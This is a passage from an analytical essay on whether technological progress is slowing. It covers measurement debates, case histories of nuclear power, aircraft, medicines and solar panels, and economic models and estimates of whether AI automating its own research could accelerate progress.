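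Free digital services are a more popular explanation. Works in Progress' *There was no great stagnation* (2022) describes experiments in which Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up a service for a year. The average was $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps. One participant in twenty could receive the money for going without the service, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The economist Chad Syverson had estimated that unmeasured gains would need to exceed $9,000 per American to explain the productivity slowdown after 2004, so these values look more than large enough.

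Estimates of how much money people would demand to give up search engines measure the whole benefit to users, while GDP mostly records what people pay. Cowen and Southwood point out that penicillin and other older inventions also brought benefits far above their price. Someone might demand an enormous sum to give up running water, so it would be unfair to add these unpaid benefits to GDP for search engines but not for older inventions. People also pay for free services indirectly, through phones and internet connections that do count towards GDP.

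Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it has become worse. Mokyr believes that it has, partly because official statistics record improvements in health care poorly and health care grew from 13.1% of American GDP in 1995 to 17.1% in 2014. But if statistics understated health care's growth by 2 percentage points every year, its larger share of GDP would add less than 0.1 points to the error in overall growth. By comparison, TFP growth fell by about 0.6 points between 1994–2004 and 2004–2014 on Gordon's figures. Mokyr accepts that free digital goods are too small to explain the slowdown alone, but thinks that new products and better quality across the economy account for a significant part of the gap.

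Other omissions from GDP make the slowdown look too mild. Unpaid household work was worth about 37% of American GDP in 1965 but 23% in 2017, as more women took paid jobs. Including it would lower average growth over the period by about 0.2 percentage points a year. Mismeasurement may account for some of the recent slowdown, but it is a poor explanation for the earlier one, because productivity growth fell sharply in 1973, decades before search engines and smartphones.

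### Constant amounts or constant percentages

Some of the apparent slowdown may come from expecting growth to be exponential. In *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon finds that TFP rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If TFP starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% in the first year. After 50 years it reaches 200, and a 2-point gain is then only 1% growth. At a constant 2% a year, it would have reached 269.

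Additive growth would gradually lower the percentage growth rate without any special cause in 1973, but it doesn't explain the sudden drop that year or the recovery in the 1990s. If TFP had been 100 in 1948 and had gained 2 points every year, its growth rate would have fallen to about 1.3% by 1973 and 1% by 1995. Actual growth averaged about 0.5% a year between 1973 and 1995.

Guzey and colleagues' graphs show the same pattern in American TFP. If TFP is a fair measure of technology, this pattern fits the fruit-tree model by either standard, because research effort rose so much.

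### What output can't separate

Economic output depends on much more than how hard inventions are to find. World output has recently grown by 3–4% a year, partly because China, India and other countries adopted technology that already existed. Output per worker also rises when people get more schooling or employers buy more machines, and its growth slows when those increases end, even if inventors are as productive as before.

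TFP is meant to exclude such influences, but does so only partly. Cowen and Southwood imagine a new painkiller that lets more people go to work, where the extra output appears in the statistics as more labour rather than better technology. When a hospital buys its surgeons augmented-reality glasses, much of the improvement can appear as investment in equipment. Conversely, a consultant who teaches well-known management methods to a badly run company can raise TFP without inventing anything.

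Recent figures are especially hard to interpret because discoveries can take years to raise productivity. Cowen and Southwood suggest that productivity gains in 2018 may have come from knowledge gained in 2004 or even 1983. Their figures end in 2019, before generative AI came into wide use, so they can't show whether AI has changed the trend. Mokyr expected AI to raise productivity only after firms had built it into their work, and noted that an observer of steam power in Britain in 1775 would also have seen little effect. Weak productivity growth in AI's first years would therefore be poor evidence that good ideas are running out. A sudden rise wouldn't prove that AI was the cause either, because stronger demand, new investment or the spread of an older technology could have the same effect.

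## Case histories: nuclear power, aircraft, medicines and solar panels

National statistics combine thousands of technologies, so they can't show why any one of them slowed down. The next advance may be technically hard, or institutions may block it or fail to fund it. Clancy's review for the OECD leaves both explanations open for the general fall in research productivity. The three models concern technical difficulty, so testing them requires separating the two causes. The history of a single technology sometimes makes this possible.

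### Hall's argument and L Rudolf L's reply

When Hall began *Where Is My Flying Car?*, he expected to blame slow progress since the 1970s on technology having to cross a "barren high desert", with information technology as the only fertile valley. He came to believe that there had been many other fertile areas, but that regulators and social movements had kept people out of them.

Hall estimates that the energy available to civilisation grew by about 7% a year from the first steam engines until the 1970s, then levelled off. Another 50 years at that rate would have multiplied it by about 30. He finds that the failed technology forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s were mostly those that needed plentiful energy, while computing, which needed little, flourished. He argues that energy levelled off because civilisation didn't switch to nuclear power, which he blames on regulation and a culture hostile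 to technology.

The 7% trend is doubtful. Over 250 years it would amount to a 20-million-fold increase, so it can at most describe the output of engines, which started from almost nothing, and not all the energy people used. Another possible explanation for the pattern of failed forecasts is that machines that move heavy objects quickly are harder to improve than machines that process information.

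The Roots of Progress' *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars*, a review of Hall's book, describes two of his other causes, one of which is centralised research funding. Hall says that a $500 million federal programme for nanotechnology attracted researchers from neighbouring fields, who relabelled their own work and attacked the original goal of building things atom by atom. Institutions may have failed to fund a promising idea, or the critics may have been right that the goal was out of reach.

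The other is litigation. Hall cites an estimate that lawsuits cost the United States about 2% of GDP, and concludes that the economy would be twice as large without them. The review credits the economist Noah Smith with the objection that the savings wouldn't necessarily compound. Saving 2% of GDP makes the economy about 2% larger, whereas doubling it would take an extra 2% of growth every year for 35 years.

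L Rudolf L, on Strata of the World, gives nuclear power and genetically modified crops as examples of walls but thinks they are exceptions. George W. Bush could hold back stem-cell research for a few years, but delaying the steam engine for centuries would have taken far more drastic measures. His very rough guess is that, over decades, the terrain matters at least several times as much as walls and stairs. He thinks the balance varies by field, with many walls in nuclear power, many stairs in renewable energy and neither in computing. Even a correct average would therefore be a poor guide to any particular technology.

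### Nuclear power

Hall and L Rudolf L agree that progress in nuclear power stalled. Hall says that the cost of plants fell by about 25% for each doubling of capacity in the 1950s and 1960s. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues examined 107 American plants in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) and found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of capacity over the whole period they studied. Changes of reactor model don't explain the rise, because costs also rose within each of the four most common standard designs. In three of those designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

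The fruit-tree model can't explain the rising cost of building plants on its own. When advances get harder, costs fall more slowly, but engineers who have built a plant for $2 billion should be able to build the same plant again for $2 billion. For the cost to rise, something else has to change, such as safety requirements, wages or builders' skill.

Costs also followed different paths in different countries. The figures below leave out interest, and the Korean ones are per kilowatt of capacity. They come from Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, and, for South Korea, from AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*

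| Country | Construction cost per unit of capacity |
|---|---|
| United States | Rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s |
| France | At least doubled over the same period |
| South Korea | Fell from $3,527 (1972) to $1,690 (1997), then rose to $1,762–2,061 for larger reactors |
| China | Halved by the early 2000s, then stayed roughly stable |

France's newest reactor, Flamanville 3, was far more expensive than its predecessors. The French Court of Auditors estimated in 2025 that it cost more than $10,000 per kilowatt, according to a correction Liu and colleagues made to their article.

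Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compiled data on 349 reactors in seven countries, including South Korea but not China. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises their conclusion that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. The institute supports nuclear power, and two of the three researchers worked there.

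Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that costs rose from the 1970s in almost every country in the data. The exception was South Korea, whose figures came from the national nuclear utility and were not independently audited. Koomey and his colleagues also consider the early decline in American costs nearly irrelevant, because the first reactors were small demonstration units.

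Koomey and colleagues' other main objection is that leaving out interest hides the cost of delays. If a builder spends evenly over the construction period and borrows at 8% a year, interest adds about 22% to the cost of a plant that takes five years and about 64% for one that takes twelve. Including interest would make the rise in American costs steeper, but it would make less difference in China, where construction usually takes five to six years.

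Liu and colleagues attribute China's low reactor costs to domestic suppliers, standard designs, stable regulation and cheap state finance. Some Chinese-made components cost half as much as imported ones, so part of the saving may come from lower wages rather than better technology. Even so, China's experience shows that costs don't have to rise as a country builds more reactors.

#### Dividing up the American rise

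The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that American nuclear costs rose in two steps, each after a major change in regulation. In 1971, a federal appeals court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that regulators had to assess the environmental effects of new reactors. Plants completed under the resulting rules took over two years longer to build and cost about 25% more. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators imposed hundreds of new requirements. Plants under construction at the time had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants.

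*Uranium Triangle* (2022) also finds a turning point in regulatory scrutiny around 1970. But costs were already rising before then, and *Cost escalation in nuclear power* links the earlier increases partly to bottlenecks among builders and suppliers. Plants built under the same rules also differed enormously in cost and construction time, so management must have mattered too. St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which was under construction during the accident, took only six years and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt.

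Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase in the cost of a standard plant between 1976 and 1987. They also studied the containment building, the steel and concrete structure around the reactor, from 1976 to 2017. They attribute roughly 30% of its cost increase to research and design changes, 30% to safety staff and procedures interfering with construction, and 40% to other declines in the performance of construction workers. In one survey, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials or because crews got in one another's way.

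In *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) used a model to compare a typical American reactor of 1987 with a better-managed one. The typical reactor cost 74% more before interest. They attribute 41% of the total overrun, including interest, to design and management, 26% to construction subcontractors, 22% to the regulator and 11% to equipment suppliers. The split is sensitive to their assumptions. When they assumed less skilled subcontractors, the subcontractors' share rose to 38%.

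Both studies probably understate the effect of regulation. Forsyth and colleagues' better-managed reactor also had to meet the 1987 rules, so comparing the two plants leaves out any cost those rules added to both. The containment study counts a thicker steel shell as a design change even if engineers chose it partly for safety. The Breakthrough Institute argues that most of the cost of regulation is built into designs in this way. Some of the extra spending may also have made plants safer, a benefit that cost per kilowatt doesn't measure.

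None of the three models fits American nuclear power well, because much of the cost increase had little to do with how hard it was to find improvements. The random model comes closest, because the trend changed abruptly and differed between countries. The fruit-tree model would have a stronger case if audited accounts showed that Korean and Chinese costs had also risen, or if American plants stayed just as expensive with lighter rules and experienced crews.

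### Aircraft

Airliners stopped getting faster mainly because drag rises steeply just above the speeds at which they now cruise, around 80–85% of the speed of sound. Air speeds up as it passes over the top of a wing, so it can exceed the speed of sound even when the aircraft doesn't. The air then slows abruptly in a shock wave, which wastes energy and can make the airflow separate from the wing.

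Flying much faster is possible but expensive. A cruising Boeing 747 produces about 17 units of lift for each unit of drag, while Concorde, at twice the speed of sound, produced about 7. Concorde's engines therefore needed about 2.4 times as much thrust for each tonne of weight. Jet engines can be more efficient at high speed, which made up for part of the difference, but Concorde still burned several times as much fuel per seat. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003.

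Regulation made the economics of supersonic airliners worse. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land because of sonic booms. The ban left manufacturers with fewer routes and fewer sales over which to spread development costs. But it didn't apply over the Atlantic, where Concorde attracted few airlines even though it saved passengers more than three hours.

Cruising speed also has a limited effect on total travel time. The Roots of Progress points out that a 90-minute flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles takes half a day, including travel to and from the airports, security checks and delays. Doubling the aircraft's speed would save at most 45 minutes. Hall argues for flying cars because they would save time by avoiding the airport. If people could travel twice as far in an hour, they could reach an area four times as large.

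Hall argues that engineers could have built practical flying cars decades ago. *Your Book Review*, an anonymous essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, retells several of his examples. Robert Fulton had a working prototype, but his backers withdrew because of the cost of meeting government production standards. Molt Taylor's Aerocar received its airworthiness certificate seven years after its first flight. Taylor was still negotiating with Ford about mass production in 1975. He claimed that federal agencies objected because there would be too many aircraft to control.

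These stories show that flying cars could fly and that rules added to their cost, but not that many people would have bought one. Taylor had an obvious interest in blaming the agencies, and Hall himself describes a difficult trade-off between high speed and convenient take-off and landing. The anonymous reviewer found the technical discussion interesting but thought the political analysis was the weakest part of the book.

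The evidence on ordinary light aircraft is better. American manufacturers delivered about 17,800 small and business aircraft in 1978, but only 928 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits over old planes for much of the fall. In 1994 Congress barred most such suits once an aircraft was more than 18 years old, and Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, started again. But by 2000, deliveries had recovered to only about 2,800. Liability was probably an obstacle, but fuel prices, certification costs, weak demand and a large stock of used planes may have mattered too.

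The fruit-tree model fits the speed of airliners well, because engineers made the easier gains first and then met a steep rise in drag. A 2025 executive order called for the repeal of the American ban on overland supersonic flight. If airlines bought many supersonic aircraft after a repeal, that would suggest the ban had mattered more, and drag less, than it now appears. For light aircraft, the evidence supports a partial wall but doesn't favour any of the three models. Records of research spending could show whether designers were making less progress for the same effort or had received less money.

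### Medicines

The best-known evidence of falling research productivity outside computing comes from drugs. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling about 80-fold over 60 years. They called this "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards). At that rate, firms have to increase their research spending by about 8% a year to keep producing the same number of drugs. Bloom and colleagues' figure of 3.5% a year is lower partly because they divided spending by wages, which have risen faster than prices.

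The decline happened even though many research tools improved enormously. Chemists could make far more compounds, machines could test them faster, and DNA sequencing became vastly cheaper. Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes:

- **The "better than the Beatles" problem.** A new drug has to improve on all the successful drugs that came before it, many of which are now cheap. A new cholesterol drug, for instance, competes with statins that cost a few cents a pill.
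- **The cautious regulator.** After each safety scandal, regulators tend to demand more evidence, and they rarely relax the requirements later.
- **The tendency to throw money at it.** Firms added staff and projects in the hope of reaching the market before their rivals, so spending rose without a matching rise in useful work.
- **The bias towards basic research and brute force.** Firms came to rely on finding a biological target and testing huge numbers of molecules against it, although success in the laboratory often failed to predict success in patients.

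The first of these closely resembles Kortum's search model. Even if new drugs were as easy to discover as ever, fewer would be worth selling because patients could already take good, cheap ones.

The other causes are mostly institutional. Stricter regulation is a barrier, while duplicated work corresponds to a λ below 1 in the idea production function. The bias towards brute force is a correctable mistake in how firms search. Scannell and colleagues did not measure how much each cause contributed, so we can't tell from their account how much of the 80-fold decline was due to rising technical difficulty.

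In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per dollar stopped falling around 2010 and began to rise. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 59 in 2018. Ringel and colleagues credit better information about the causes of disease, including genetic evidence, and a shift towards diseases with few existing treatments, where a new drug has less competition.

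Some of this improvement comes from counting every drug equally, whether it is for 5,000 patients or 50 million. Of the 59 drugs approved in 2018, 34 were for rare diseases. Approvals have since levelled off at around 50 a year while research spending has kept growing, so drugs per dollar may be falling again.

Covid-19 vaccines show how much institutions can affect how soon a medicine becomes available. Several reached the public within about a year, because governments paid for factories before the trials had finished and regulators reviewed results as they arrived. L Rudolf L thinks deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers would have saved further months. These measures shorten the wait for a vaccine that scientists have already designed, but they don't make it easier to design one.

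Medicines fit the fruit-tree model up to 2010, if "difficulty" includes the need to beat existing drugs. The change in trend after 2010 is more like the random model. Comparing diseases would be a good way to test what caused the earlier decline in research productivity. If productivity fell just as quickly for diseases without any good treatment, competition from old drugs could not be the main cause. If it fell much less where regulators accepted weaker evidence, as they did for early AIDS drugs, that would suggest regulation was a bigger cause.

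### Solar panels

Solar power is the clearest example of stairs. A German law of 2000 let owners of solar panels sell their electricity to the grid for about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the market price, and guaranteed that rate for 20 years. Electricity customers paid for the scheme through their bills. Germany's solar capacity rose from about 0.1 gigawatts in 2000 to 18 gigawatts in 2010. Manufacturers, increasingly in China, built large factories to meet the demand.

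Prices had been falling long before that. According to Our World in Data, solar modules cost about $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, after adjusting for inflation. The price fell about 20% for each doubling of total capacity. But subsidies didn't always lower prices immediately. In the mid-2000s, demand grew faster than the supply of purified silicon, and module prices stopped falling for several years.

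Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) traced the 97% fall in solar module costs between 1980 and 2012 to changes such as more efficient cells, cheaper silicon and larger factories. They estimated that policies to enlarge the market, in Germany and elsewhere, accounted for about 60% of the decline, because growing sales encouraged firms to do more research and build bigger plants. This estimate depends on how they assigned each change to a cause, but it suggests that deliberate policy contributed a great deal to the fall in costs.

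Subsidies don't work equally well for every technology. Governments have also supported nuclear power for decades, but its costs haven't fallen as those of solar panels have. Koomey and colleagues argue that this is because of how the two are made. Factories make identical solar panels by the million, while each large reactor takes many years to build on site. A solar manufacturer can therefore try a change, measure the result and try again many times before a single reactor is finished.

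The contrast is evidence for L Rudolf L's view that terrain is important, because similar support led to very different results. But the comparison is imperfect, because solar panels never faced anything like the licensing process for reactors, and an accident at a solar farm can't contaminate the surrounding region.

Solar power is a valley in Hall's technium, but its progress also fits the fruit-tree model if production is a fair proxy for effort, as in the earlier discussion of Wright's law. The price falls 20% with each doubling of total production, so total production must grow nearly ninefold to halve the price. Direct data on solar research would be a better test. If prices had kept falling at the same rate while the number of researchers and the money spent stayed constant, progress would not have become harder, and the fruit-tree model would be wrong for solar power.

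### Why chosen cases can't establish a trend

Hall wanted to explain disappointing progress, so he wrote about technologies that had disappointed. Someone explaining rapid progress could write an equally detailed book about solar panels, computer chips and DNA sequencing.

Suppose that 30 out of 100 technologies have become harder to improve, 30 have become easier and 40 show no trend. A researcher who picks four at random has a less than 1% chance of getting four that have become harder, but one who already knows the technologies' histories can pick four such cases every time.

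Some cases are also easier to notice than others. L Rudolf L remarks that if nobody had invented the internet, few people would realise what they were missing. We know about the Aerocar because Taylor built one before he ran into trouble. If a rule or a lack of funding discourages inventors before they build anything, there may be no record of what they would have made. Technical dead ends can also go unrecorded when engineers give up on an idea without publishing their results. Famous cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often walls, rather than terrain, hold technology back.

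A fairer test would start from a list made before the outcomes were known. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. In 2002, Richard Albright had judges assess the list, and they decided that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. In computing and communications, about 80% had. This is good evidence that progress was uneven, with computing well ahead of other fields, but it doesn't show whether technical difficulty or institutions held back the others.

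## Measured returns to AI research

AI systems can write code, run experiments and look for better ways to train their successors. If they do enough of this work, each advance in AI also increases the research effort that goes into the next. By contrast, a better solar panel does very little to help engineers design the next one, and the number of solar researchers depends on budgets and salaries but hardly on the quality of the panels.

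Kremer's model contains a similar loop between technology and population, but each turn took decades because children have to grow up. A company can copy an AI researcher as fast as it can copy a file, if it has the chips to run the copies.

### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort S grows in proportion to A. The idea production function then becomes:

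growth rate of A = θ × A^λ × A^(−β) = θ × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β. When β is positive, this means that r, the ratio of λ to β, is above 1. If β is zero or negative, growth speeds up for any positive λ.

The table takes λ as 0.6 and assumes that the first doubling of A takes six months:

| β | r | Change in growth rate with each doubling of A | Length of the tenth doubling |
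|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | +7% | 3.2 months |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | None | 6 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | −10% | 15.3 months |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. In the first row, the tenth doubling takes about 270 times as many researcher-years as the first doubling. It still takes less time, because 512 times as many AI researchers are working on it. Progress can therefore accelerate even if the fruit-tree model is right about difficulty.

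The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ affects how sharply. With r at 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before if λ is 1, and 76% as long if λ is 0.6. The constant θ affects only the speed of progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a similar model, in which more productive research speeds up progress without changing whether progress amplifies itself.

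AI systems don't yet do all the research, so a more general version of the condition is useful. Let f, for feedback, be the percentage by which research effort rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. Growth then varies as A^(fλ−β), and progress accelerates on its own only if

f × r > 1

Full automation on a fixed stock of chips corresponds to f = 1. If f is only 0.25, because people and other inputs still matter a lot, r has to exceed 4.

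### Estimates of r for software

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in human programmers' effort. Erdil and colleagues did this for five kinds of software. The ranges in the table cover 90% of the probability, except for chess, where the figure in brackets is a standard error.

| Software | Growth in efficiency | Measure of effort | r |
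|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess) | 55% a year | Tests run per day | 0.83 (± 0.15) |
| Computer vision | Doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| SAT solvers (finding a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions) | Doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
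| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | Doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

Only the chess estimate comes from a detailed record of 255 efficiency measurements. For each of the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for growth over the whole period. They started from a very wide range of possible values of r, centred on 1, and used that figure to narrow it. The central estimates therefore depend partly on the starting assumptions, and on whether the number of authors is a fair measure of effort.

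The chess record also shows that a simple method of estimating r can be badly wrong. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the value from the full analysis. This method works only if efficiency growth has settled at a rate that the growth in testing can sustain. With the estimated values of λ (0.39) and β (0.48), Stockfish was improving much faster than that, and its growth rate should have been falling by about a sixth every year.

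Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that r for AI software is roughly 1 to 4. Eth and Davidson start from the figure of 1.4 for computer vision, which they consider the most relevant field with usable data. They then adjust for improvements that this figure omits. Better prompting, fine-tuning and supporting software multiply the gains from better training algorithms, which might up to double r. Counting new abilities, as well as old ones achieved with less compute, might double it again.

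These two adjustments are judgment calls, and they make a large difference. They overstate the returns if the extra improvements came from people missing from the original count of researchers, because a fair estimate would include those people's effort as well as their results.

Forethought's other evidence is weaker. The median improvement across algorithms of all kinds was 28% a year on problems with large datasets, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, but the same simple division went wrong for chess, and the measure of effort here is much cruder. Eth and Davidson themselves advise taking the estimate with "an especially large grain of salt".

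*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses a default r of 1.25, based on the work of Erdil and colleagues. With its λ of 0.4 and β of 0.32, each doubling of efficiency would speed up growth by about 6% if AI did all the research. A slightly lower λ or higher β would turn this mild acceleration into a slowdown. For computer chips, r is about 5 in Bloom and colleagues' data, but chips can't do chip research without software.

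### Can research grow without more chips?

The main objection to these estimates is that while the number of programmers was growing, the computing power available for experiments also increased enormously. AI researchers need computing power because they test ideas by training models. Erdil and colleagues warn that a count of researchers may leave out this growth in computing power. If so, the estimates of r are too high, and AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would achieve less than the historical record suggests.

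Suppose that software efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles and computing power for experiments grows 3.3-fold. Counting only researchers, r is ln(3)/ln(2), or 1.6. If researchers and computing power each account for half of research effort, effort grows 2.6-fold a year and r falls to about 1.2. If the supply of chips is also fixed, more efficient software increases only the number of AI researchers, so f is 0.5. The product of f and r is then 0.58, and progress slows down.

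This calculation still assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for missing chips. If testing each idea takes a fixed amount of chip time, they can't, and adding a thousand AI researchers would only lengthen the wait for chips.

Forethought takes the objection seriously enough to cut its estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2 when hardware is fixed. But it also gives several reasons why researchers might get around the shortage:

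- Better algorithms make each experiment cheaper. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, anyone with a laptop could experiment at that scale.
- Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.
- Plentiful AI researchers could plan experiments more carefully, catch errors before running them and stop each one as soon as its result is clear.
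- Some research, such as work on prompts and supporting software, needs little computing power.

The argument about cheaper experiments is weaker than it seems. Experiments became cheaper in the past for the same reason, so estimates of β from historical data already include the benefit. The other arguments are stronger because they concern things that AI researchers might do differently from human researchers, though nobody has yet shown how much difference these would make.

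The way AI companies use their computing power suggests that experiments matter a great deal to them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on the final training of models it released. The rest went on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a product. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. These companies' supply of chips was growing quickly, so the estimates don't show how well they would adapt if that growth stopped.

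Hans Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that improvements in training algorithms raised efficiency about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but 1.5-fold for small ones. Some algorithms may be worth using only when there is enough computing power to exploit them.

In an extreme version of this idea, a model's capability equals its training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and A. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more. Software progress would then depend on increases in computing power making new improvements possible. In Hall's picture, each increase would open another small valley. Forethought accepts that researchers may have been picking the easiest fruit at each new scale.

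Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the same data. Computing power was growing, so researchers looked for algorithms that worked well with more of it. If it stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Past data can't separate the two explanations, because leading AI companies have never had to go long without additional chips.

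Training time could be a further obstacle. Companies typically train their most powerful models for months, and a new generation of AI researchers can't start work until its training is finished. Forethought replies that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If efficiency improved 30-fold, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. Training time would delay an acceleration more than prevent it, but only if efficiency keeps rising fast enough to allow both shorter training and more effective computing power.

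Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers can replace computing power, using changes in the relative cost of the two. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive and suggest that an AI company could settle the matter by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

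### Fruit within an AI agent's reach

The calculation with f and r treats AI researchers as interchangeable with human ones. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are already improving AI software, but they find some kinds of improvement much more easily than others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the top of the tree.

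Let h be the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach. (Cunningham and Shetty call it λ, which has another meaning here.) People can reach all of them. If u is the amount of searching by people and v the amount by agents, the share of improvements that nobody has found yet is:

h × e^(−(u+v)) + (1 − h) × e^(−u)

Suppose that agents can reach 40% of improvements and search five times as fast as people for the same money. Starting from an untouched tree, each would find:

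| Units of spending | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 18% |
| 2 | 35% | 33% |
| 3 | 38% | 45% |
| 5 | 40% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 86% |

The agents make faster progress at first, but people overtake them between the second and third units of spending. The cheapest plan is to spend about the first unit on agents and the rest on people.

In the idea production function, more AI researchers speed up progress for as long as they keep working. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents produces a one-off gain, after which human progress continues at its old proportional rate. A second run of the same agent also adds much less than the first, because both look for the same apples. Cunningham and Shetty estimate, very loosely, that in March 2026 an agent could advance a well-studied piece of software by as much as a professional would in one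 week to one month. The agent then needed a stronger model or better supporting software to make further progress.

Some of the evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Across 77 successive records since May 2024, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, or by about 4% per record. Two patches from AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9%, while Muon, a new method developed by human researchers, had saved 21%. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI systems because Muon came early and, as with speedrunning records, later improvements tend to be smaller no matter who finds them.

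The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on his own small training program for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11% faster. Karpathy had missed all of them, but he didn't consider any of them groundbreaking.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a more direct comparison that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published in July 2026. In the same kind of training contest, human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. An AI agent made its first improvements for less, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, as the fruit-tree model predicts. However, the agent's curve comes from a single run, and the human cost comes from interviews with contestants.

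Agents may still reach the higher branches, because a stronger model raises h and better AI software produces stronger models. Suppose every apple an agent picks makes the next agent one centimetre taller. If each centimetre just above its reach holds more than one apple, every generation grows by more than the last. If it holds fewer, growth dies out unless people pick some of the higher apples.

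The outcome depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach, and this number can change with height on the tree. Agents might move quickly through a part crowded with fruit and then stall below a bare part. That pattern is much closer to the random model than to the other two, even though all the agents pick the lowest fruit first.

### Capabilities, computing power and staff

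AI capabilities have grown quickly, but so has the effort behind them. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and has since risen fairly steadily, by about 14 points a year.

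Meanwhile, the leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing 3.3-fold a year, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. If research effort triples every year while the index gains 14 points a year, the effort needed for each further point doubles about every nine points, so by this measure AI fits the fruit-tree model.

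The choice of scale is partly responsible. Each doubling of computing power adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, so each further point takes more computing power than the last. METR instead measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates this at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic developed and METR tested in March 2026.

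According to several recent estimates, the time horizon is doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At the recent rate it grows eightfold a year, so it doubles almost twice for each doubling of research effort. Difficulty still rises on this scale, but slowly. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so the latest trend is uncertain.

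Both measures sped up around 2024, perhaps because AI researchers had started to benefit from their own tools. Other possible explanations include faster growth in spending and the new method of training models to reason at length before answering. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* warns that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and that it can begin to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible.

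To estimate r for AI, one needs the growth of software efficiency separately from the growth of computing power. Researchers usually measure efficiency by how much less computing power a newer method needs to match an older result. Forethought and Cunningham and colleagues report these estimates:

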